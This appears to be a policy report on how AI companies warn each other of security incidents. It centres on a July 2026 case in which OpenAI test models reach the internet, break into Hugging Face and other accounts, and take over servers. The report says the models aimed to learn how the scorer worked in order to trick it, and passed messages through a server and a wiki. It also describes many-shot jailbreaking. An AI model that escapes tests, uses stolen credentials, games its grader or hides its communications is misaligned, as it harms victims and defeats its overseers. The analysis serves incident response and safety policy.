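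Anthropic would also have had trouble knowing who could make commitments for OpenAI that weekend. The directors had the legal power to appoint a chief executive, but most of the staff were soon threatening to leave. Within five days, the job passed from Altman to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, then to Emmett Shear, an outsider, and back to Altman. Until Altman returned, a rival that had only his number would have given an urgent warning to someone who no longer had the authority to act on it.

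Microsoft was better placed to follow events. Nadella met OpenAI's board, and Robertson and colleagues reported from Murati's testimony that she told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that Sutskever had signed the petition to bring Altman back. Business ties also gave Microsoft and OpenAI many working contacts below the level of top executives. Anthropic had acquaintances at OpenAI but no comparable business relationship.

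The directors wanted a new leader for their company and were not responding to a security incident. A merger between two competitors would also have invited antitrust scrutiny. The call shows that the leaders could reach each other quickly, but it is weak evidence of whether they would have shared technical details of a break-in.

### Why Amodei distrusts Altman

Amodei and Altman are a harder test of whether personal contact helps, because they know each other well and that seems to be part of the problem.

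One early quarrel was about cooperation between AI companies. In 2017 an adviser Amodei had hired proposed that OpenAI, then a small non-profit, could coordinate the work of other AI laboratories and eventually connect them with the US government. Brockman saw this as a way to raise money by selling advanced AI to governments. According to the Wall Street Journal article in To Vima, the buyers would have included Russia and China, and Amodei was so appalled that he considered quitting.

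In early 2020, by the same account, Altman called Amodei and his sister Daniela into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board. Altman said he had heard this from another executive. Daniela brought in the executive, who said she had no idea what Altman was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began to shout. The reporters do not name their sources, and people who later became competitors have reasons to remember the incident differently. But if Amodei remembers it this way, he would have some reason to doubt a sudden call from Altman about what someone else had done.

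Altman went to Amodei's house near the end of 2020 to ask him to stay at OpenAI. Amodei wanted to report directly to the board and refused to work with Brockman. That December he and six colleagues announced their departure at a company-wide video meeting. OpenAI removed them from the meeting, cut off their email and locked their laptops while one of them was still typing in the chat, according to 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026). This Chinese article summarises an excerpt from Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles*, for which Roose interviewed more than 150 people and obtained internal emails and messages.

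Companies often cut off departing staff this way, and for good reason. The negotiations beforehand, which the departing group code-named "The Divorce", are more telling. The two sides discussed how many employees and what research material Amodei's group could take, how long each side would refrain from poaching, and whether they could criticise each other publicly. 量子位 does not mention any discussion of how the two companies would warn each other of danger. That would have seemed a remote concern in 2020, since one of them barely existed.

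### The Pentagon dispute

The feud became much more public in February 2026. Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT, and Altman called them "clearly dishonest", as Fortune (2026) reported. Later that month, at an AI summit in New Delhi, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had the technology leaders on stage join hands, but Altman and Amodei touched elbows instead.

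The more serious clash began on February 27, when talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on permission for "any lawful use", and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, announced that he would designate Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. Within hours OpenAI accepted the language Anthropic had refused, though it said existing law already prohibited domestic surveillance.

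Amodei wrote an angry memo to his staff that day or soon after. He called OpenAI's approach "safety theater", described Altman's public statements as lies and called OpenAI's employees gullible. Someone leaked the memo to The Information. On March 5 Amodei apologised for the memo's tone and said that it did not reflect his considered views (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'*). He said he had written it within hours of a chaotic series of announcements.

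Amodei made a limited apology in a public statement that was mostly about Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon, saying he regretted how he had put things. On the same day, Altman said it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they disliked who was in power, which Nolan took as a veiled reply. By then OpenAI had conceded that its deal looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and had renegotiated parts of it.

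Neither Nolan nor the Wall Street Journal article mentions a call or private message between the two men during the dispute, though they may have spoken without telling reporters. The exchange that became public consisted of a leaked memo, a statement on a website and remarks that did not name their target, which is a bad way for two companies to sort out anything urgent.

Relations between the companies' employees were apparently better. Many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting the limits Anthropic wanted on military use, so an Anthropic engineer with a problem that week would have had sympathetic people to call at OpenAI, though reading that Amodei thought them gullible might have made them slightly less sympathetic.

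Amodei might still have acted on a real security warning from Altman. Anthropic's staff could have checked a report of stolen passwords in minutes, much as Soviet ships could check what Johnson said about the American carriers in 1967. But if Altman had said that an OpenAI model had entered Anthropic's network by accident and copied nothing, Amodei would probably have wanted to see the logs before believing him.

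### Lunch in Évian and a joint statement

On June 17, 2026, less than four months after the Pentagon deal, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis attended a working lunch with heads of government at the summit of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, in Évian-les-Bains, France. The lunch was closed to the press, but the French presidential office had published the guest list beforehand (Constantin, 2026, *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit*). Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, described it as only the second formal G7 summit session with business leaders, after a meeting with internet executives in 2011.

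Altman and Hassabis sat on either side of Donald Trump, while Amodei sat next to Emmanuel Macron, the French president and host. Axios' *New global order* (2026) confirmed some of what they said. Altman proposed an international forum to set standards for testing AI, and said no single lab should make the decisions. Hassabis wanted a standards body led by the United States. Amodei urged democracies not to splinter. All three wanted democratic countries to stay ahead in AI.

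These positions are compatible, and the three men evidently shared a meal without incident, but they were speaking to presidents and prime ministers rather than to each other. Eleven chief executives attended, and Macron kept the tensions between the companies out of view, according to Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). If the three also talked privately in Évian, they have not said what they discussed.

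The same three leaders jointly called for laws to prevent people from using AI to create biological weapons. According to Semafor, they warned that AI systems outperformed virologists with doctorates on many biological questions. This is better evidence of cooperation than the lunch, because each had to agree to put his name beside the others'. Amodei did so alongside a man he had accused of lying, which suggests that the feud does not stop the two men from working together when they want the same thing.

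The statement is much weaker evidence of direct contact. Policy staff can agree a text by email over several weeks without the chief executives speaking. It was also a request for governments to act, whereas a security warning is a request for a rival company to act, often within hours and perhaps at some risk to its reputation. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Altman was predicting that he would meet Amodei, Musk and Hassabis to plan for AI's dangers, and that he mentioned private discussions he would not describe.

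### Relying on a leader's phone number

There is a reasonable case for relying on personal ties between leaders. A chief executive who knows the caller may act without waiting for proof, and can call in staff at any hour. Friends can also admit uncertainty. One could say "I think one of our models may have got into your system" right away, while a lawyer might spend a day rewriting that warning before it was sent.

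Such candour has become riskier. Amodei's memo to his staff reached a reporter within days, and Musk's lawsuit put years of private messages in front of a jury. Executives now have good reason to telephone and write nothing down. That protects them, but it's a poor way to pass on technical information. An account name that one chief executive repeats from memory to another, who then repeats it to an engineer, may well be wrong by the time the engineer hears it. The designers of the 1963 hotline chose text partly to avoid misunderstandings of this kind.

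A rival may also use what it hears to compete. When OpenAI learned in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, Altman immediately ordered his staff to speed up a competing product, and the company released ChatGPT two weeks later, according to four unnamed people cited in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. That news did not reach OpenAI as a safety warning, but a company that admits its unreleased model broke out of a test also reveals what the model can do. Its leader might reasonably hesitate to tell a competitor who reacts that quickly.

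Company heads can call each other directly only if they have each other's numbers. Hassabis seems able to reach most of the others. The head of a Chinese laboratory, or the founder of a small company whose servers an AI model has broken into, may know none of them. The G7 lunch included the heads of several European and Japanese companies, but meeting Altman there does not mean they have a number that he answers. A system based on acquaintance works best for the companies that already have the most staff and the best security, and leaves out many of those they could harm.

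The head of one AI company has no duty to answer a call from the head of another, and a caller who gets no reply cannot tell whether the other leader is asleep or has chosen to put off a rival's call. Robert Kennedy and Anatoly Dobrynin had the backing of governments that wanted their conversations to succeed, whereas two chief executives may have shareholders who would prefer them not to speak.

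Staff turnover damages some personal ties and creates others. Sutskever went from OpenAI's chief scientist to a competitor who hadn't spoken to Altman for months. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* noted that OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of Google's best-known AI researchers, in June 2026. His move gave Google's researchers a former colleague at OpenAI whom they could call. Such contacts may be more useful than friendships between leaders, because the people who move are often closer to the technical work. They are also unreliable, since nobody plans these moves with emergencies in mind.

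The trial testimony, interviews and press accounts of these leaders' relations include no case in which a call between them helped contain a security incident. Hassabis's remark about working with Anthropic on security protocols comes closest, but it describes preparation rather than an emergency. The November 2023 call took place during an emergency for OpenAI, but it was about who should run the company.

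Personal ties are therefore a sensible second route. If the security desk at company B doesn't respond, the head of company A can call the head of B and ask for someone to look at the message. The leaders would not need to discuss the details or even like each other much, and the people who understand the technical information would still exchange it in writing. But this only works if company B has a security desk to contact.

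## How OpenAI and Hugging Face made contact after the July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models reached the internet without permission during an internal test of their hacking skills. They entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material related to the test.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the break-in on Friday, July 17, but only to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. Neither company realised until the following Monday that OpenAI's models were responsible. Readers can reconstruct the delay from the detailed accounts both companies later published.

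### From the intrusion to the announcement

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August 26 technical report. The time of the last action comes from Hugging Face's reconstruction, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8, 00:06 | Models under test at OpenAI reach the internet |
| July 11, 04:38 | The models obtain internal data from Hugging Face's production systems |
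| July 13, 14:14 | Last recorded action of the intrusion |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in and says it has told law enforcement |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its data |
| July 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials, and the companies find that they are investigating the same intruder |
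| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The models were active in Hugging Face's production systems for about 58 hours. OpenAI sent its alert just under six days after that activity ended and more than eight days after it began.

Published accounts disagree about several of these dates, mostly for simple reasons. Hugging Face dates the attack from July 9 because its reconstruction includes the models' activity on an outside computer they used as a base. The models did not get into Hugging Face's production systems until July 11.

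The date when Hugging Face detected them is less certain. In its notice of Thursday, July 16, Hugging Face said it had done so "earlier this week", which suggests Monday, July 13. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which points to the Saturday before. Both may be true, since several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during the attack but nobody put them together in time, according to an IT firm's summary, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The weekend probably slowed the company's response, and it has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

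Accounts also differ on the date of OpenAI's customer enquiry. Willison, summarising OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, gives July 16. The technical report gives July 17, and is more likely to be right because OpenAI wrote it later, after a fuller investigation. Reuters reported, in a story carried by CTech as *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, that the companies did not communicate about the hack until around July 20. Its sources were Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and three unnamed people. They may not have known about a routine question from a customer, or may not have counted it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained several inaccuracies but declined to specify them.

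The public announcement came ten days after the intrusion, and OpenAI says it told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. The Tom's Hardware headline could give the different impression that OpenAI knew what had happened and waited ten days to admit it.

### Two investigations of one intruder

The July 19 alert was about the models' activity inside OpenAI, and at first nobody there linked it to Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the models had stored in an account at another company. The responders contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials cancelled.

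Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. It also said that it had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account in its own investigation. OpenAI told the Black Hat audience that it had not recognised the connection until this exchange, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

That is a little surprising, because Hugging Face had announced four days earlier that an AI agent had taken credentials from it, and OpenAI was now holding Hugging Face credentials that its own agents had collected. Somebody at OpenAI may well have suspected a connection before making contact. Reuters' unnamed sources say that staff had found signs of the escape in internal logs over the weekend, but staff could have known that the models had escaped without knowing where they had gone.

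Each company could check the details that settled the question in its own records. OpenAI's explanation of the models' behaviour was less reliable. In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test, and Hugging Face reached the same conclusion in its reconstruction. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later examined the models' written reasoning and found that the models already had a way to produce the answers. The models had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

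OpenAI's first account of the motive was at best incomplete, but Hugging Face could cancel a password without knowing the motive.

### OpenAI did not know

The longest delay was inside OpenAI. The models reached the internet eleven and a half days before the July 19 alert, and there had been earlier signs of trouble.

In late May an OpenAI team saw models leaving messages for each other on an internal server and using the internet when they were not supposed to. On June 27 a monitoring tool detected suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to the same hacking test, but the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop. On July 5, after the server broke down, responders found that the models had taken control of it. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on July 7.

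The people in charge of the July 5 response did not understand the significance of the messages, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The team that had seen the messages in May had evidently not passed on what it knew to them. OpenAI, like the American government during the Able Archer exercise of 1983, did not know that it had anything to report.

Even the eventual discovery was partly luck. An attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, set off the alert on July 19. If the models had not attacked OpenAI's systems that Sunday, the company might have taken longer to discover the break-in.

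OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The comparison favours the system, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with this incident in mind. But if the claim is right, a duty officer could have stopped the test by Friday, July 10. By that morning the models had found 14 working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. OpenAI could have shut down its own models without help, but only Hugging Face or the users could have cancelled the credentials.

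A hotline would have been most useful at that point. A day later, ordinary messages might no longer have been private, because by the evening of July 11 the models had a working credential for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform.

### The companies did not connect their evidence

Three days passed between OpenAI's customer enquiry and the exchange about credentials. A hotline would have been more likely to shorten this delay than any other, because the two companies were already in contact.

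The enquiry was reasonable, since OpenAI keeps material on Hugging Face and wanted to know whether any of it had been stolen. But OpenAI asked as a possible victim, which gave Hugging Face no particular reason to search its evidence for OpenAI's name. Whoever sent the enquiry may not have known that OpenAI had dealt with a compromised server two weeks earlier.

A call between the two security teams might have gone differently, and a single remark from either side might have been enough. Hugging Face could have read out the name of the storage account and asked whether OpenAI recognised it, or OpenAI could have mentioned that models taking a hacking test had recently broken into one of its servers.

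A hotline could have saved at most three days at this stage, and possibly less. Hugging Face has not said when it first noticed the OpenAI server in its evidence, and on July 16 it did not know which company's model was responsible. Its staff had to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, many of them disguised, and noze notes that a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. If Hugging Face did not find the server name until the weekend, the companies would have had less to work with in a call that Friday.

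Hugging Face could also have made the first call, even without knowing who had attacked it. The intruder had gone after datasets connected with two tests of AI hacking ability, and only a limited number of organisations run such tests on powerful models. Hugging Face could have asked the security teams at the leading developers whether any of them was running such a test.

OpenAI had the most to gain from an earlier call. Hugging Face had expelled the models by July 13, so the call would not have protected its data. But the models went on attacking OpenAI's own systems, and on July 19 they gained full control of a research cluster. A question from Hugging Face on July 14 or 15 might have prompted OpenAI to stop them several days earlier.

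Public notices are slower and less specific than private contact, but they can reach a culprit the victim has not identified. Hugging Face's notice described the intruder as an autonomous AI agent and gave an email address for security concerns. It did not name the storage account or list other details that another company could have searched for. Publishing those details might have tipped off the intruder, but security desks could have shared them over a private line with less risk.

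### OpenAI announced its part the next day

OpenAI told the public about a day after it made the connection, in a post on its website. A hotline would have made little difference to that timing. In the post, OpenAI presented the two companies as partners and included a statement from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who called the incident "possibly the first of its kind".

OpenAI and Hugging Face had not had time to agree on everything. The Record noted that they gave materially different descriptions of how the models had got in. OpenAI also did not say which data the models had reached or how long they had had access. It was probably right to announce quickly rather than reconcile the two accounts first, since other companies needed to know that this could happen.

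### Help with the investigation

Hugging Face had another reason to want a direct line to AI developers that week. When its staff tried to analyse the intruder's commands with commercial AI models, safety filters blocked the requests because the commands looked like an attack. Tom's Hardware identifies the models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers.

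Someone with the right authority at Anthropic might have been able to arrange an exception. After OpenAI and Hugging Face made contact, OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its models with fewer restrictions for security work. But if Hugging Face had gotten that access a week earlier, it would have been sending the evidence to the company whose models had attacked it. Hugging Face saw it as an advantage that the data had stayed on its own machines.

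### Modal and the other affected services

The models had also broken into an application that belonged to a customer of Modal Labs, a New York cloud provider, and used it as their base for the attack on Hugging Face. They first ran code there on July 9.

Modal's name became public 19 days later, on July 28, when its chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed a Reuters report. Bubna said that the customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was not compromised, according to Nolan (2026), *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*. He gave Axios the same explanation (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*). Neither statement included when Modal found out or who told it. OpenAI referred both publications to an update on its website, which did not name Modal.

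According to that update, the models used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. They used two of the four accounts in the attack and only read data in the other two. OpenAI said it would continue to notify the services' owners directly.

The models entered accounts belonging to a service's customers. If OpenAI tells a storage company, the company still has to tell its customer, much as an American warning about a Chinese bank would have to pass through Beijing. The customer may be a single researcher with no security staff. Going through the service is sensible because OpenAI might not have that person's address, but it adds another step where the warning can be held up.

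OpenAI was much quicker to reach JFrog, which makes the software on the compromised server. Responders found on July 5 that the models had taken control of the server, and OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6. Reporting flaws to software makers is an old practice. Many companies have staff who expect such reports, and both sides know roughly what the reports should contain. OpenAI had no equally familiar procedure for telling a company that an OpenAI model had broken into it.

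### What Hugging Face asked for

Within days, the contact had moved from security staff cancelling passwords to executives discussing amends. On July 25 Delangue wrote on X that he had met OpenAI executives and asked for several things, including $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defences and the release of details of the hack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). The article does not specify whether Altman attended the meeting.

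Delangue wanted the agents' full execution traces, the step-by-step records of what the models did. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, two days after his post, OpenAI had agreed to neither demand.

Hugging Face asked for the traces because it had only part of the record. It could see what had happened on its own machines, and it had recovered some of the models' logs from the outside computer they had used as a base, but OpenAI had the rest. The traces would also have revealed a good deal about an unreleased model and OpenAI's research systems, which would explain why the company hesitated.

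The security teams kept working together during this bargaining, and OpenAI contributed to the reconstruction that Hugging Face published on July 27. Their cooperation is a good reason to keep urgent technical contact separate from negotiations between executives. If the same people had handled both, either company might have been tempted to withhold a server name until it got an answer about the money.

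### How other developers learned the details

Other AI developers had a strong interest in the details because their own models might do the same thing, and some of their staff had to ask for them in public. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at its rival Thinking Machines, asked on X for a detailed transcript. He wanted to know whether the main agent had been aware of the hacking or whether the agents working under it had drifted from its goals. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman had avoided journalists' questions the day before, saying that the investigation was still going on.

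Schulman presumably still knows people at OpenAI and could have asked them privately, and perhaps he did. But a former colleague could hardly have given him a transcript from an unreleased model, and a private answer would not have helped the rest of the industry.

Hugging Face published its reconstruction of the intrusion on July 27, a week after the two companies made the connection. OpenAI's researchers spoke about it at Black Hat on August 5, and the company published its technical report on August 26, which was 36 days after its first announcement. By then Altman had said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. The public record does not show whether OpenAI also briefed its competitors privately during those five weeks.

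METR and Redwood published their own findings on the same day. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt was among those who had publicly demanded answers in July, and had published a 13-point list of questions. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning.

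This could work as a compromise in future cases. A company will not want a competitor's engineers to read such records, but it may let independent researchers read them and publish what other developers need to know. However, six days was a short time, and OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at July 7 to 13, which left out most of the earlier warning signs and everything the two companies said to each other.

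### Similar cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic, Google and Meta have also acknowledged that their models entered outside organisations' systems during tests in 2026. A fair comparison with OpenAI would need the date on which each affected organisation heard, who told it, and whether it had already noticed the intruder. Public announcements don't establish this, because a developer may have called the victim weeks before announcing the incident, or the victim may have found the intruder first, as Hugging Face did. The publicity around the OpenAI case is therefore not a safe basis for judging whether the other three companies handled notification better or worse.

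### The five questions applied to July 2026

Neither company's account describes any rule about who could call. OpenAI made its July 17 enquiry as a customer, while its July 20 message came out of the security investigation. The two teams apparently didn't need a chief executive to introduce them. This informality probably saved time, but it may also explain why the July 17 enquiry led nowhere, since nobody had decided that questions about a break-in should go from one security team to the other.

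Hugging Face had a public security address but no known duty to answer OpenAI within a set time. It still replied on July 20 with useful information. OpenAI has since promised a protocol that will settle who decides about pausing tests and about notifying affected parties "where appropriate", a phrase that leaves the company a lot of discretion.

The published accounts do not explain how Hugging Face authenticated the people who contacted it. Knowing the stolen credentials would not have proved their identity, because the thief would have known the credentials too. The name of an OpenAI server in Hugging Face's evidence made their story far more believable, but it could not prove that a particular caller worked for OpenAI. An existing customer relationship may have helped Hugging Face confirm this.

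Both companies took some legal risk by sharing information. Hugging Face had already reported a crime, and Reuters' source said the FBI knew about it before OpenAI made contact. A cautious lawyer might have advised Hugging Face to give the server name to the FBI rather than the company that owned the server. OpenAI was telling the victim of a reported crime that its models were responsible. Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Delangue said publicly that he believed there had been no malicious intent, but OpenAI could not have counted on that when it got in touch.

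Hugging Face's systems would have been just as safe if nobody there had answered on July 20, because the company had already expelled the models and begun replacing its credentials. OpenAI had also started shutting down the tests the previous evening without consulting anyone. The two companies would have kept investigating the same intruder separately. A failure to answer would have done far more harm on July 10, when the models had the 14 credentials but had not yet broken in.

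## Information sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI and Hugging Face had to work out how to deal with each other during a break-in. Six large American AI companies already have a standing arrangement to exchange security information through the Frontier Model Forum. In 2026, three of them reportedly used it to track companies that were copying their models. This is the closest thing to an organised channel that frontier developers are publicly known to have, but they seem to use it mostly to share information that stays useful for weeks or months.

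### Six members and a small budget

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It still had six members in June 2026, according to *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, its executive director's written statement to a House subcommittee.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and that its safety reviews can delay a release. It must also help fund the Forum for at least three years, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. These criteria exclude most potential victims. A small cloud provider, or a platform like Hugging Face that mainly hosts other people's models, would have trouble qualifying even if it badly needed a warning.

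Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is the most obvious company missing from the Forum. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI signed a White House accord on AI safety practices on September 29, 2026, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It is therefore willing to make voluntary commitments alongside its rivals, and its reasons for staying out of the Forum are unclear. Nvidia and the leading Chinese developers are not members either.

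Each member has one seat on the board, and most of the directors work on policy or governance. OpenAI is represented by its head of national security policy and Anthropic by its head of global affairs, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). People in these jobs can negotiate an agreement, but they are unlikely to be the ones who carry out urgent technical work, such as cancelling a password at night.

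Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes about five employees, allowing for holidays and illness. That would be a large expense for the Forum, which had revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year, but a trivial one for its members.

### The agreement of March 2025

On March 28, 2025, the Forum announced that every member had signed an information-sharing agreement, in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Sharing is voluntary, and at that stage only members could take part. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

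- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, and data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupted material in the training data.
- Threats are attempts to get into a frontier model or manipulate it. A member might share who is behind an attempt, how it works, or a technical trace such as a network address.
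- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting on its own.

Whether this scheme covers the stolen credentials in the earlier example may depend on which system they open. Credentials for the servers where company B keeps its models clearly point to a threat, but the agreement may not cover credentials for B's payroll system, even though an intruder could start there and reach the models. An engineer who finds the file at 2 a.m. shouldn't have to work out whether the agreement covers it.

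The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all connected with safety or security, such as testing a model, improving defences and repairing flaws in the recipient's own systems. A company that hears about a rival's new hacking model may prepare for similar attacks, but it may not use the information to plan a competing product. The restriction would be hard to enforce, because engineers who have read a report can't forget it when they plan their next model.

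One of the nine uses is incident response, which the Forum defines as improving response plans "in advance". The drafters seem to have had preparation in mind more than a live emergency, though B could probably still cancel a leaked password as a repair to its own systems.

The Forum has published summaries of the agreement rather than its text. Its public updates do not include the number of reports, how quickly they arrive or which staff receive them. They also do not explain whether a member can warn one company while leaving out the others, or what happens to a member that misuses a report. Some secrecy is sensible, since a list of working jailbreaks or security contacts would help attackers, but a yearly count of reports would reveal much less.

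### Following a jailbreak report

Jailbreak reports are the easiest kind to trace, though only partly. In 2024 Anthropic described a technique called many-shot jailbreaking. The user fills a very long prompt with dozens or hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds a real one at the end. Models tend to continue the pattern and answer it. The technique also worked on other companies' models, so those companies needed to know about it.

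In the year before the agreement, the Forum helped notify researchers at other member companies about several jailbreaks that Anthropic had found, though it hasn't specified which ones. It did the same with OpenAI's reports on people misusing its models. The companies published this material anyway, so these early notifications were a fairly safe way to practise sharing information.

Members later began exchanging more sensitive material. In February 2026 the Forum reported, in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that members had shared whole repositories of jailbreaks. The permitted uses suggest that a recipient can run the prompts against its own model, see which ones succeed and train the model to refuse them. The Forum has also drawn on the exchange to prepare test datasets and guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate or dangerous research.

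The Forum reports concrete improvements at its member companies, but it has not published an example, with a date, of one company's warning leading another to make a specific fix. Such an example would make the claim more convincing, because the members fund the Forum and want its information sharing to look useful.

Sending a jailbreak warning also doesn't show how fast the channel is. Retraining a model takes days or weeks, so a recipient who reads the warning the next morning has usually lost little. But an intruder with a working password can do a lot of damage overnight.

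### Tracking the companies that copy models

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation becomes adversarial when an outsider does it in violation of the terms of use for the teacher model, often through disguised accounts.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all complained publicly in February 2026 about attempts to copy their models. Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On April 6, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three American companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts.

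Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, but its report is easy to believe because the Forum had published a brief on the subject six weeks earlier. In June, Meserole also told Congress that companies needed clearer guidance on what they could share under antitrust and export control law, and that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

The companies have not disclosed exactly what they sent each other, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains why they might need each other's help. Someone trying to copy a model may ask it to write out its reasoning on many hard problems, correct someone else's reasoning, or explain how it would grade an answer. Honest researchers make the same requests, so the copying is hard to detect.

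Suppose 400 accounts at Anthropic each ask a few hundred such questions. Any one of them may look like a diligent student's account. If OpenAI has just closed a group of accounts that used the same payment cards and nearly the same wording, Anthropic has a good reason to examine the 400 together.

The Forum presents distillation mainly as a safety problem, because a student model can pick up the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. A copied model that writes good code but has had little safety training would be useful to hackers. This worry is reasonable, but the companies' commercial interests would have been enough reason to cooperate. An article in Just Security argues that Chinese laboratories are eroding the economic foundation of American leadership by taking capabilities without paying to develop them. The customary line between acceptable and unacceptable distillation is also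 partly commercial. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that distillation by researchers is largely seen as legitimate as long as they aren't trying to build commercial competitors.

Anthropic loses almost nothing by warning OpenAI that a competitor is trying to copy Claude. The warning discloses that someone thought Claude was worth copying, which does little harm to Anthropic's reputation. The competitor will probably try to copy OpenAI's models too, so Anthropic can expect similar warnings from OpenAI in return.

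### Would they report their own failures?

The exchange shows that an organised channel can work while the companies' leaders are quarrelling. Bloomberg reported it about a month after Dario Amodei apologised for the memo in which he had called OpenAI's staff gullible. If the report is right, people at both companies were still trading information about suspicious accounts.

It is much weaker evidence that either company would use the Forum to admit that its own model had escaped from a test. Such an admission would mostly benefit the recipients, while the sender would reveal what an unreleased model can do, give its rivals an embarrassing story and might create evidence for a lawsuit. The sender could hope that its rivals would be equally frank when their own models misbehave, but it couldn't be sure.

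Anthropic's jailbreak reports are a partial counterexample, since they described flaws in Anthropic's own model. But its rivals' models often had the same flaws, so Anthropic was not admitting to anything worse than they would find in their own models. A company that reported a break-in by its model could be admitting to a problem its rivals did not have.

Companies have been slow to disclose at least some failures of this kind. In 2026 OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on tasks. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public that September. OpenAI may have told the other members privately. The agreement would probably have allowed that, because it covers worrying kinds of model autonomy, but OpenAI had no duty to tell them.

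A group led by Nvidia has proposed a separate scheme, called SAFE, for sharing reports of AI agents' failures and near misses. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* quotes a specialist who welcomed the scheme and expected near misses to be the most valuable part, because an agent that "probes a boundary and fails never gets published". Companies should also find near misses easier to admit, since no victim could sue them. A report of the suspicious network activity that OpenAI noticed in late June, before its models reached Hugging Face, might have helped other developers running similar tests.

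### Sharing, reporting and responding

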